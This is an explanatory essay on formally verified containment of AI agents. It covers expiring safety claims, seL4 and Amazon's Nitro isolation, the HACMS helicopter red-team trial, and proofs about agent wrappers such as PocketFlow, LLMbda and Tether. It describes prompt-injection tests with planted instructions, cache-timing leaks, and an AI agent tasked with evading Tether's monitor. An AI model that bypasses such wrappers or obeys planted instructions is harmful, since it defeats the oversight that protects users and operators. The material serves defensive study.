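Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort customer complaints. A wrapper lets the agent read complaints and save files in one folder, and rejects everything else. Engineers have proven this for every action that any model could propose. The company also relies on the operating system to stop the agent from going around the wrapper, and nobody has proven that part. Several events should end the guarantee, at least until someone has checked it again:

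- The company installs a new model. The theorem about the wrapper survives, because it covers every possible proposal. Test results for the old model lapse, including any evidence that it does not try to attack the operating system.
- An administrator adds a tool or a permission, such as a browser with its own internet connection. The wrapper still rejects forbidden file operations, but the agent can now publish the complaints online without using the wrapper at all.
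- A dependency changes. For instance, a new version of the file library follows shortcuts that lead out of the folder. The wrapper approves a file inside the folder, and the library writes it somewhere else.
- AI models become much better at attacking software. The engineers may have trusted the operating system because breaking it would take a skilled team weeks. If a model can do it cheaply, that reason no longer holds, even though the company has changed nothing.

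The fourth event, an improvement in attackers' abilities, is the easiest to miss and can happen within months. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that the models could break into any particular company, but a safety case written in April and due for review after a year could have relied for months on an outdated view of what attackers can do.

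The FAA's orders for the 787 are a useful pattern for writing a guarantee that expires. They identify the aircraft, the interval between restarts, the event that ends the duty, the later software versions that count, and the official who can approve exceptions. A claim about the complaints agent could take the same form:

| Part of the claim | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Property | The wrapper carries out only two kinds of action: reading complaints and writing files in the complaints folder. |
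| Configuration | Wrapper 2.1, file library 5.3, operating system 8.4 and model version 12, with no tools except "read" and "write". |
| Assumptions | Every outside effect passes through the wrapper. The library writes only where the wrapper tells it to. The operating system withstands attackers as capable as those in the February 2027 test. |
| Start | 1 March 2027, after the security engineer has confirmed the configuration. |
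| End | 31 May 2027, or the first event below if that comes sooner. |
| Events that void it | Any change to the configuration or permissions; a newly reported flaw in the library or operating system; evidence that a model can defeat comparable defences. |
| Who checks | A program outside the agent's reach compares versions and permissions every hour and stops the agent if they differ. The security engineer reviews the other events weekly. An outside assessor decides on renewal. |

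A program can check versions, permissions and dates, but a person has to judge whether a new attack defeats "comparable defences". The company should decide in advance what happens when the claim lapses, because otherwise the agent is likely to keep running while people discuss what to do. Here the agent stops until the assessor renews the claim.

Choosing the end date also takes judgement, since the wrapper's proof doesn't yield a figure of three months the way the 787's counter yielded 248 days. The claim still needs an end date, because some of the events that should void it happen in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told the public, and until then other companies had no announcement to react to.

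## Isolating one program from another: seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The company with the complaints agent trusted its operating system to stop the agent from bypassing the wrapper, although nobody had proven that the operating system would. Engineers have proven this kind of isolation for a few systems in use. The best known is seL4, the operating-system kernel whose unproven parts came up earlier. A more recent one is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which has kept customers' programs apart in part of Amazon's cloud since June 2026.

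### Why isolation suits proof

The basic design is older than either system. In 1981 John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" for a minimal component that divides a computer into isolated compartments, as Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* recounts. Such a kernel stays small because it only enforces boundaries that other software has chosen. It doesn't decide which programs run or how much memory each one gets. Programs can reach it only through a fixed set of requests, so engineers can prove what the kernel does with each request.

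The property also doesn't depend on what the isolated program is trying to do. The proofs about ACAS X needed assumptions about how pilots and intruders would fly, whereas Klein assumes in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that untrusted components will "do anything in their power to subvert the system". A proof that covers every sequence of requests also covers the sequence a hostile program would choose. This holds whether the program is a virus or an AI agent, even if it is millions of lines long.

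Suppose a computer runs an agent and a payroll program. Isolation then consists of three properties:

- **Integrity:** the agent cannot change the payroll program's data without permission.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent cannot learn the payroll program's data without permission.
- **Availability:** the agent cannot take memory or other resources away from the payroll program without permission.

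Confidentiality is the hardest to define, because a program can learn a secret without reading it. The usual definition, noninterference, compares two runs that start out identical except that a salary is 3,000 in one and 4,000 in the other. The agent makes the same requests in both. If it also observes the same things in both, it cannot have learned anything about the salary.

Now suppose the payroll program finishes and the kernel gives its memory to the agent:

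| What the kernel does | Agent sees if the salary is 3,000 | Agent sees if the salary is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the memory as it is | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Erases the memory first | 0 | 0 |
| Erases the memory, but returns status code 1 if the salary was above 3,500 and code 0 otherwise | 0, code 0 | 0, code 1 |

Only the second kernel satisfies noninterference. The third never reveals the exact salary, but it fails because the agent learns whether the salary is above or below 3,500. To prove noninterference for runs of any length, engineers show that if two states look the same to the agent before a step, they still look the same afterwards, and then apply induction.

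Programs that can never communicate are of little use, so seL4's developers proved a form of isolation that lets information flow only through permitted channels.

### From specification to binary

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Permissions take the form of capabilities, tokens that refer to an object, such as a block of memory, and state what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for an object has no way to refer to it.

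At the time of the first proof, in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain how they designed the kernel to make the proof easier. For example, they limited the proof to a single processor and switched off interrupts while the kernel was running, except at a few chosen points. The proof therefore did not have to cover cases where other code changed the kernel's data halfway through an operation.

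The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states what each request does.
2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The team derived it from a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easier to reason about than C.
3. The C code is what programmers wrote by hand for speed.
4. The binary is what the processor runs.

Refinement proofs connect the first three, much as they connected the B models for line 14. Line 14's engineers translated their last model into code automatically, but the seL4 team proved that handwritten C followed the specification. For some processors, automatic tools also check that the binary matches the C, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

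The team proved the security properties about the abstract specification, which was much easier than proving them about the code. One of these properties, authority confinement, is that no program gains more authority than the system's access policy allows. Refinement extends such results to the code, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues note in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that confidentiality needs extra care. For example, if a specification requires only that a request return some number, code that returns a secret salary meets it.

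*Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, reports that the first proof took 200,000 lines to verify 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

The project took about 25 person-years, including research, new tools and work that the team later abandoned. About 12 of these went into the kernel proof. Klein puts the cost at about $700 per line of code overall and less than $350 for the kernel proof alone, and estimates that the same team could verify similar code for about $230 per line. He compares this with a quoted $1,000 per line for evaluation at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, but concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair because the Common Criteria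 mostly address security properties and verification is only part of their certification process. Klein and colleagues estimate that verification was about five times as expensive as ordinary good-quality engineering.

*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has added a proof of confidentiality to seL4's existing proofs of correctness and integrity on 64-bit Arm processors. The new proof covers the kernel's implementation code. Which other proofs apply depends on the processor and settings, so users have to compare their configuration with the project's published list.

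seL4's developers report no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009. They have found defects in unverified configurations, such as the one for multiple processor cores, and small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified ones. This is the developers' own record, but the code and proofs are public, so outsiders can look for counterexamples. It also suggests that the assumptions are the best place to look for trouble.

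### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4's developers publish a list of assumptions, and the security theorems add conditions on how users configure the system. Some of the ways they could fail are:

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The hardware behaves as modelled | A cosmic ray changes a bit in memory |
| The handwritten assembly and start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
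| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The kernel withdraws a block of memory from a program, but an outdated cache entry still lets the program use it |
| Devices do not overwrite memory | A network card copies incoming data over the kernel |
| The access rights are the intended ones | Someone gives the agent write access to the payroll data |

Some of these assumptions could be proved. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists a proof of memory isolation for a model of virtualisation that includes caches. That proof is about a different system, so it does not remove the assumption from seL4.

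The assumption about devices is particularly relevant to AI because the accelerators that run large AI models, like many other devices, usually read and write memory directly, without going through the processor that runs the kernel. For the proof to carry over, engineers must also verify the drivers that control such devices.

Access rights are easy to get wrong because even a small drone's computer can have tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. seL4's developers built a program that sets up the rights from a written description. They also proved that, in supported configurations, the result matches the description. A person still has to check that the description gives each program the correct permissions.

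The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing because its model has no clock. Suppose the agent and the payroll program share a cache. The agent fills the cache with its own data, waits, and reads the data again. If the payroll program has meanwhile processed a 1 in a secret key, it has pushed the agent's data out of the cache, and the read takes 50 cycles. If it processed a 0, the read takes 1 cycle. The agent reads the same values in both runs, so the runs are indistinguishable in the model, but the agent can tell them apart by timing the read. If the agent can do this 1,000 times a second, it learns a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

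Engineers have to deal with timing leaks by other means. The integrity proof does not have this gap, because timing a read does not change another program's data.

### An attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In 2013 a red team of professionals hired to attack the system gained enough control of the original version to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

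Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, then did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter's mission computer on seL4. This computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, while a separate flight computer flies the aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes the design as used on a small quadcopter with the same basic architecture. The camera and Wi-Fi software ran on Linux inside a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer. A small trusted component held the cryptographic keys and passed only authenticated commands to the flight computer. Linux could send messages to this component but could not read the component's memory or contact the flight computer directly.

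The red team had the documentation and source code, according to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*. DARPA's case study *HACMS* reports that the team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the compartment that ran the camera, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. Even with full administrator rights on the Linux machine, the team could not get out of the compartment or disrupt anything else.

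DARPA repeated the test in flight with two test pilots on board. On a flight in February 2017, the attacks came from rogue camera software and a virus introduced by an infected USB stick during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

DARPA claims in a case study that nobody has hacked the system to this day. The red team's report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The programme had ruled out of scope some of the vulnerabilities found in the original vehicles. For the quadcopter design, Klein and colleagues also excluded radio jamming and attacks that overwhelm the radio link, and assumed that the cryptography was strong. The two accounts may therefore be compatible,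 but Draper left the details of the remaining vulnerabilities to separate assessment reports.

Some attacks use messages that look valid. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the project's high-assurance autopilot protected only against malformed messages. Draper Laboratory mentions a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine command and resends it later. Isolation cannot stop this if the command arrives through a permitted channel.

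The trial also cannot show how much of the improvement came from proof. The original software was monolithic, so an attacker who broke into one part could reach everything. The engineers divided it into compartments and, on the quadcopter, rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines. They also fixed vulnerabilities the red team reported. Compartments on an unverified kernel might have stopped many of the same attacks, but the trial did not test such a version. No theorem covered the security of the whole helicopter.

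The trial did show that engineers can put large, unproven programs inside a proven boundary without first making them trustworthy. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since taken software that coordinates several drones and run it unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. The test was a simulated surveillance mission that included real hardware.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud companies run virtual machines for many customers on the same physical computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor, introduced in 2017, also contained device drivers, business logic and other features, which made it hard to verify. Amazon therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a small separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

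The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and where to run them, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It has to send requests to the Isolation Engine, which checks each one before acting. If the Isolation Engine works as intended, a bug elsewhere in the hypervisor cannot expose a customer's data, so engineers can concentrate on proving the smaller component correct.

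Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four kinds of property that Amazon's engineers have proven:

- Nobody can read or change a virtual machine's private data without authorisation.
- Every verified request does what its specification says.
- The code never encounters a run-time error.
- The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

Each request has a contract that specifies how the engine must respond. In an example from Amazon Science, a virtual processor requests that the engine switch it on. It must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. The proofs also show that the code always finishes.

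The engineers wrote the component in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and used Isabelle/HOL, the same proof tool as seL4's developers. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when Amazon announced the component in December 2025, and 330,000 by its general release in June 2026. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop checked about a quarter of a million lines in half an hour, so their length is no obstacle to checking them.

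The component runs on Graviton5, a processor with 192 cores, so Amazon could not avoid concurrency the way seL4's first proof did. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports that the engineers used two other tools to verify the locks and barriers that coordinate work across cores.

The proofs cover less than the first announcement suggested. Mulligan wrote that the component behaves as specified "for all operations". According to a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proofs currently cover the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests, and part of the code that handles aborts (instructions that the processor could not complete). They still plan to cover the management of devices such as network cards, and the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a virtual machine when a device needs attention.

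The proofs also assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. The confidentiality theorem permits certain disclosures, because a virtual machine sometimes has to give information to the hypervisor, for example to send data over a network. An assessor therefore needs to see the list of permitted disclosures, since a theorem that permitted too many would still be true but protect very little.

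None of Saidi's four properties concerns timing. Amazon reduces timing leaks by limiting which hardware customers share. It states that virtual machines do not share processor cores or those cores' level-1 and level-2 caches. Graviton5 also has 192 MB of level-3 cache, a type of cache that cores usually share, so a customer with very sensitive data would want to know how Amazon divides it.

### Who has checked Amazon's proof?

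Amazon wrote the proof, sells the product and supplied most of the published information about both. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), an Amazon presentation, lists only one outside review under "independent validation", conducted in 2023 by the security firm NCC Group. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine Amazon's claims, but its review covered the interfaces that administrators use and predated the Isolation Engine. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) calls the new boundary a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud currently offers, but cites no independent examination of the proof.

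Paulson, who defended program proofs in his reply to Fetzer, co-wrote Chong and colleagues' abstract. He brings expertise but is not an outside assessor. In June 2026 Saidi wrote that Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Reviewers could then check the specifications and the hardware model, which matter more to check than the individual proof steps because Isabelle/HOL already checks those. seL4's users can inspect its code, proofs, specifications and hardware model now.

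A review would also have to be updated as the product changes. Amazon announced a new generation of its hardware, Nitro V7, on 1 December 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). The existing proof relies on a model of the Graviton5 processor, so Amazon's engineers need to confirm that the model still fits before the company can make the same claim about machines with different hardware.

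### Claims about AI deployments

The complaints company could strengthen its safety case by running the agent in one isolated virtual machine and the wrapper in another, with a single channel between them. The isolation proof would support the claim that the agent cannot read or change the wrapper's memory. If the agent's machine also had no network connection or shared storage of its own, the company would have good evidence for effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect passes through the wrapper. The trusted component on the helicopter had a similar role, because Linux could reach the flight computer only through it.

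Like the wrapper's proof, this evidence would still hold if the AI model changed, but it might not if hacking skills improved greatly. The company would have to keep reviewing the hardware, the compiler and the unverified device code, because a stronger attacker could look for flaws there.

The claim would also cover only the machine that runs the agent's software. Large models usually run on accelerators, often in a different computer. A proof about isolation on Graviton5 does not rule out another customer reading the model's weights or the complaints from an accelerator's memory.

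Isolation does not protect anything inside the agent's own compartment. If an employee leaves a database password there, the agent can read it. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits to an older Amazon isolation product, likewise lists precautions for developers to take themselves, including protection against side channels such as timing.

Isolation also doesn't ensure that the agent uses its permissions well. Suppose the company lets the agent send email, and the agent sends a customer's medical details to a stranger. Every isolation theorem still holds, because the message travels through a permitted channel and no program reads or changes another's memory. To prevent this, the company needs rules about which messages the agent may send, and the wrapper has to enforce them.

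## Software wrappers around AI agents: PocketFlow, LLMbda and Tether

An AI agent acts through ordinary software. The language model only produces text, which a wrapper parses into a proposed action and then executes or blocks. Because the wrapper is conventional code, engineers can write a specification and prove that the code meets it, as they do for trains and aircraft. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers what matters most for AI security. Permission systems for agents ranked third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the report's authors work for companies that sell related services.

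Recent proofs about wrappers assume that the model may propose any action, and show that the wrapper lets through only permitted ones. The result therefore holds whether the model is well trained, mistaken or manipulated by a malicious document. seL4's developers likewise assumed that hostile programs could attempt any action, and engineers who use run-time assurance make the same assumption about flight controllers.

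### Four actions and one rule

Suppose the agent that sorts customer complaints has only four actions. It can read a file, save a draft reply, flag a complaint for a human, or stop. The one rule is that it may read only inside its workspace, the folder `/complaints/`. The wrapper keeps a log of every file it opens:

```
Read(path):   if path is inside /complaints/
                  then add path to log and open the file
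                  else do nothing
Draft(text):  draft := text
Flag(n):      add n to flagged
Stop:         running := false
```

The invariant is that every path in the log is inside `/complaints/`. The proof is by induction on the number of actions:

- At the start the log is empty, so no path in it can break the rule.
- If the model proposes reading a file inside the folder, the log gains one path, which has just passed the test. The older paths were inside already.
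- If the model proposes reading any other file, the log stays the same.
- The other three actions never change the log.

The invariant therefore holds after one action, after two, and after any number. Here is one possible run:

| Proposed action | Wrapper's response | Log afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read(/complaints/17.txt) | Opens the file | 17 |
| Read(/payroll/may.txt) | Does nothing | 17 |
| Draft("Dear customer...") | Saves the text | 17 |
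| Read(/complaints/18.txt) | Opens the file | 17, 18 |

The proof covers every run, including this one, in four short cases because the wrapper's response never depends on why the model made a proposal.

### The theorem and PocketFlow

Royce Moon and Lav Varshney turn this argument into a general theorem in *Containment Verification* and apply it to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents. A developer describes an agent as a graph of steps, and PocketFlow's main loop moves from one step to the next according to the action the model proposes.

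The theorem describes a wrapper as a transition system with five parts:

```
T = (S, A, E, s0, →)
```

*S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions that the model can propose, and *E* the set of boundary events, meaning effects on the outside world. The system starts in state *s0*. The arrow relates each state and action to the pairs of event and next state that may follow, and there must always be at least one such pair. A refused action produces an event with no effect. In the example, `Read(/payroll/may.txt)` produces such an event and leaves the state unchanged. The safety policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is a condition on a single step and may refer to the old state, action, event and new state.

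Moon and Varshney use two such systems, an abstract model of what the wrapper may do and a concrete model that follows the program. The concrete system refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

1. Their starting states match.
2. Whenever their states match and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and their new states match too.
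3. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

Matching states need not be identical. As in the B method, a list in the program can represent a set in the abstract model.

The theorem has two premises: the abstract system obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines the abstract one. If both hold, the concrete system also obeys its policy for every sequence. The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the concrete system and applies the same actions to the abstract one. Conditions 1 and 2 guarantee a matching abstract run. That run obeys the policy by the first premise, so by condition 3 the concrete run does too. The mathematics is simple, and most of the work is in establishing the premises for a particular program.

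Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, checked both premises for PocketFlow. The proof covers an interface with four kinds of action and establishes three properties:

- Every file path that the agent reads starts with the workspace's path.
- Every tool that the agent calls is on a list of allowed tools.
- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed maximum.

The third property is a time-bounded guarantee with a horizon counted in steps. It does not limit how long the agent runs, because a single step could take an hour.

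The other two properties are also weaker than they may sound. If "starts with" compares characters and the workspace is `/complaints`, the path `/complaints-archive/2019.txt` passes even though it leads to another folder. The rule about tools covers which tool the agent calls but not what the tool does.

Dafny also translates the proven program into Python. The translator, the Python runtime and the code that converts the model's text into an action are all part of the trusted base. Moon and Varshney tested the resulting program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

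### Every effect must pass through the wrapper

The theorem applies to a real agent only under effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect passes through the wrapper and appears in the model as an event. PocketFlow's proof does not establish this. If the agent's process has its own network connection, or if an allowed tool can start other programs, the agent can bypass the main loop. Engineers have to close these routes by other means, such as seL4's isolation.

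Other recent proofs need the same assumption. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a superhuman adversary but assumes that it can reach its environment only through the monitor. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) assumes that the software running an agent can intercept every tool call. A safety case needs separate evidence for this assumption from the deployed system: a list of the agent's network connections, file permissions and tools, and tests that the agent has no other working route to its environment.

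*L3M* (2026) describes a wrapper written in the proof language Lean and is unusually explicit about what it does not prove. Its theorems cover individual checks, and only an informal argument supports the claim that these checks together protect the whole running system. Users can also give an agent an unrestricted shell, which can run any command on the computer, but *L3M* excludes such a shell from its confinement argument.

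### Specifications that check nothing

Moon and Varshney generated PocketFlow's specifications and proofs with a pipeline in which two Claude models explored the code, wrote the formal statements and repaired failed proofs. An AI that has seen the code might write a specification that merely describes it, so the pipeline hides the code from the step that derives the safety property. Airbus ran a similar risk when developers wrote code before writing the contract for it.

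To measure the effect of hiding the code, Moon and Varshney compared runs with and without this restriction for two example agents. One agent reads files, and the other looks up documents to answer questions. Each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Dafny took only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check the proof for each path through an agent.

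Every specification also had to pass three quality gates:

- It had to be valid Dafny.
- If the pipeline removed nearly all of the invariant and emptied the proofs, verification had to fail. A specification that still passed would demand almost nothing.
- If an AI inserted a plausible mistake into the part of the proof that links the two models, verification had to fail again.

Some specifications passed all three gates but left the most important effect unchecked. The template for the safety property had lists of tool calls and allowed tools, but the second agent's sensitive action was reading documents. When the AI could see the code, it detected that the template had no place for documents and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call in the list is allowed" was then vacuously true, because there were no calls to check.

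The AI that could not see the code did better because it treated each document as a tool, so the rule covered document reads. The gates did not detect the difference because they tested other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list in a safety property is non-empty in some reachable state. Without this check, an assessor who sees a successful proof and three passed gates still has to read the specification to find out which actions it covers.

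### Cedar policies in a deployed product

Amazon sells a product that applies automated proof to a smaller part of the problem. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools. The gateway checks every request against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language, then allows or denies the request. The rules are kept outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without modifying the agent.

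Cedar is simple enough for a program to analyse every possible request. If one rule permits refunds below €100 and another forbids refunds above €0, each looks sensible alone, but together they block every refund. An automated prover can find this conflict without trying amounts one by one. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product checks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, which would catch some vacuous rules. AWS also analyses the whole set of rules when a customer attaches it to a gateway, and rejects the set if it finds an error. These proofs about the rules don't show that the rules express what the company wanted, or that the agent can't bypass the gateway.

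Writing good rules is hard even with such checks. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used AI to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. The Cedar rules covered more of the policy than the 23 rules another team had implemented by hand. Mondl and colleagues then applied the Cedar rules to recordings of the agent at work. These included 86 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record and which the other team's safeguards already covered. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of those runs.

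Mondl and colleagues, whose company sells agent controls, present this as evidence of coverage. But an agent that can almost never update a record is of little use to a hospital. Many of the blocks came from rules requiring the agent to ask for confirmation first. A live agent might have asked after a refusal, but a recording can't show whether it would have. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that developers may switch off protections that interfere too often.

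Cedar also evaluates each request separately. It keeps no record of what the agent has already read, and some important rules depend on that history.

### Following information: LLMbda and CaMeL

Suppose the company lets its agent pay refunds. The agent should use account numbers from the company's own records, not from a complaint, since anyone can send a complaint. Both are strings of digits, so the wrapper can't distinguish them by checking the payment request alone and needs a record of where the number came from.

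Information-flow control keeps track of this by attaching labels to data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built it into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Their examples use the label U for untrusted data and S for secrets. Whatever the program computes from several values carries all their labels:

| Value | Labels |
|---|---|
| Account number from the company's records | None |
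| Account number from a complaint | U |
| Customer's balance | S |
| Text combining the complaint and the balance | U and S |

The refund tool can then refuse any account number that carries U.

Labels must also track how data affects a program's decisions. If a program pays €50 when a complaint sounds angry and nothing otherwise, the number 50 comes from the program, but whether it is used depends on the complaint. LLMbda therefore adds U to whatever the program computes in that branch. The conversation with the model also has a label, because anything the model writes after reading a complaint may depend on that complaint. To keep the main conversation free of U, a program can make a temporary copy of it and let the model read the complaint there. The copy returns an answer labelled U, and LLMbda then discards the copy.

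The central theorem is a version of noninterference, the property that seL4's developers proved for confidentiality. A language model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares the probability of each visible result when only a secret differs. It makes one limited exception, allowing a secret to affect whether a program finishes. If a program fails to finish in 1% of runs with one secret and 3% with another, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most 2 percentage points, the average of the two failure rates. If the program always finishes with both secrets, the probabilities are identical.

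The theorem, which Lean checked, covers every program in the language, including programs the model writes while the agent is running. The interpreter that runs these programs and calls the model is part of the Lean development, which leaves less room for a mismatch between the theorem and the software in use. The trusted base still includes Lean, the network code and the labels developers give to data sources. The theorem treats all data sources as part of the program, so connections to real banks or websites would need further work.

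Strict labels make some ordinary tasks impossible, such as paying a bill stored in a file, because the payment must depend on untrusted text. LLMbda therefore has a command, endorsement, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. If the program first reduces the value to one of eight known categories, an outsider can influence at most three bits (2³ = 8). Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secrets.

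They compared their agent with CaMeL, an earlier system. In CaMeL, one model plans the work without reading untrusted data, and another reads the data but cannot call tools. CaMeL also tracks labels, but it has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found places where it lost track of them. The test was the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some runs contain planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. There were 16 tasks, each repeated three times:

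| System | Model | Tasks completed without planted instructions | Runs in which planted instructions succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, label checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, label checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, label checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
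| CaMeL, label checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Planted instructions succeeded against LLMbda's agent in 2 of 1,296 runs, including runs with a third model. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and someone had replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, so the labels did not stop the payment.

The results show that an agent with proven label tracking can be about as useful as one with no label checks, but they give much less evidence of how much safety the proof adds. Even with its label checks off, CaMeL let planted instructions succeed in only 5 of 622 completed runs. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and planted instruction, the agent's plan would never contain the actions that the instruction needed. The developers also ran the comparison themselves, its margins of error are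 wide, and their agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

### Commands with unknown effects: Tether

Developers define the meanings of PocketFlow's actions and LLMbda's tools in advance. Coding agents usually work through a shell instead, where a single command may run a program that reads and writes hundreds of files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that tries to enforce proven rules on such agents.

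In Tether's running example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then issues the same upload command again. The wrapper should allow the first upload and refuse the second. Tether can do this because it gives each file a label and updates the labels as data moves. Before a command takes effect, Tether runs it on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules permit these actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

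The Lean proofs begin after this translation, and some of them hold for any set of rules. These show that a required rule always applies, even if someone adds more permissive ones, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves every label unchanged. Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the 24 rules they used in their experiments, for abstract action sequences of any length. For example, data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machines, and an agent cannot gain administrator rights after it has read untrusted data.

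No theorem shows that the translation from system calls to abstract actions is correct. If the translation misses that a file was copied, the new file keeps a harmless label and the proven rules permit its upload. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating sequences of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They carried out each sequence in many different ways and compared the results. They also asked an AI agent to get around the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after three rounds of repairs. This is useful evidence, but the agent used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is weaker than Google's current best models. A stronger agent might find gaps it missed.

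For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, one about system administration (MonitoringBenchHonest) and one about software engineering (LinuxArena). They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, which uses a language model to judge commands:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmful runs blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
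|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs, but the test included only runs in which it could observe and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues also examined other runs that they could replay. Of these, it appears, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena required a judgement about content that can't be expressed as a rule on system calls. In another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, agents used background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet follow data through. The paper doesn't report how many runs were excluded, so the perfect score can't be converted into a detection rate for either benchmark as a whole.

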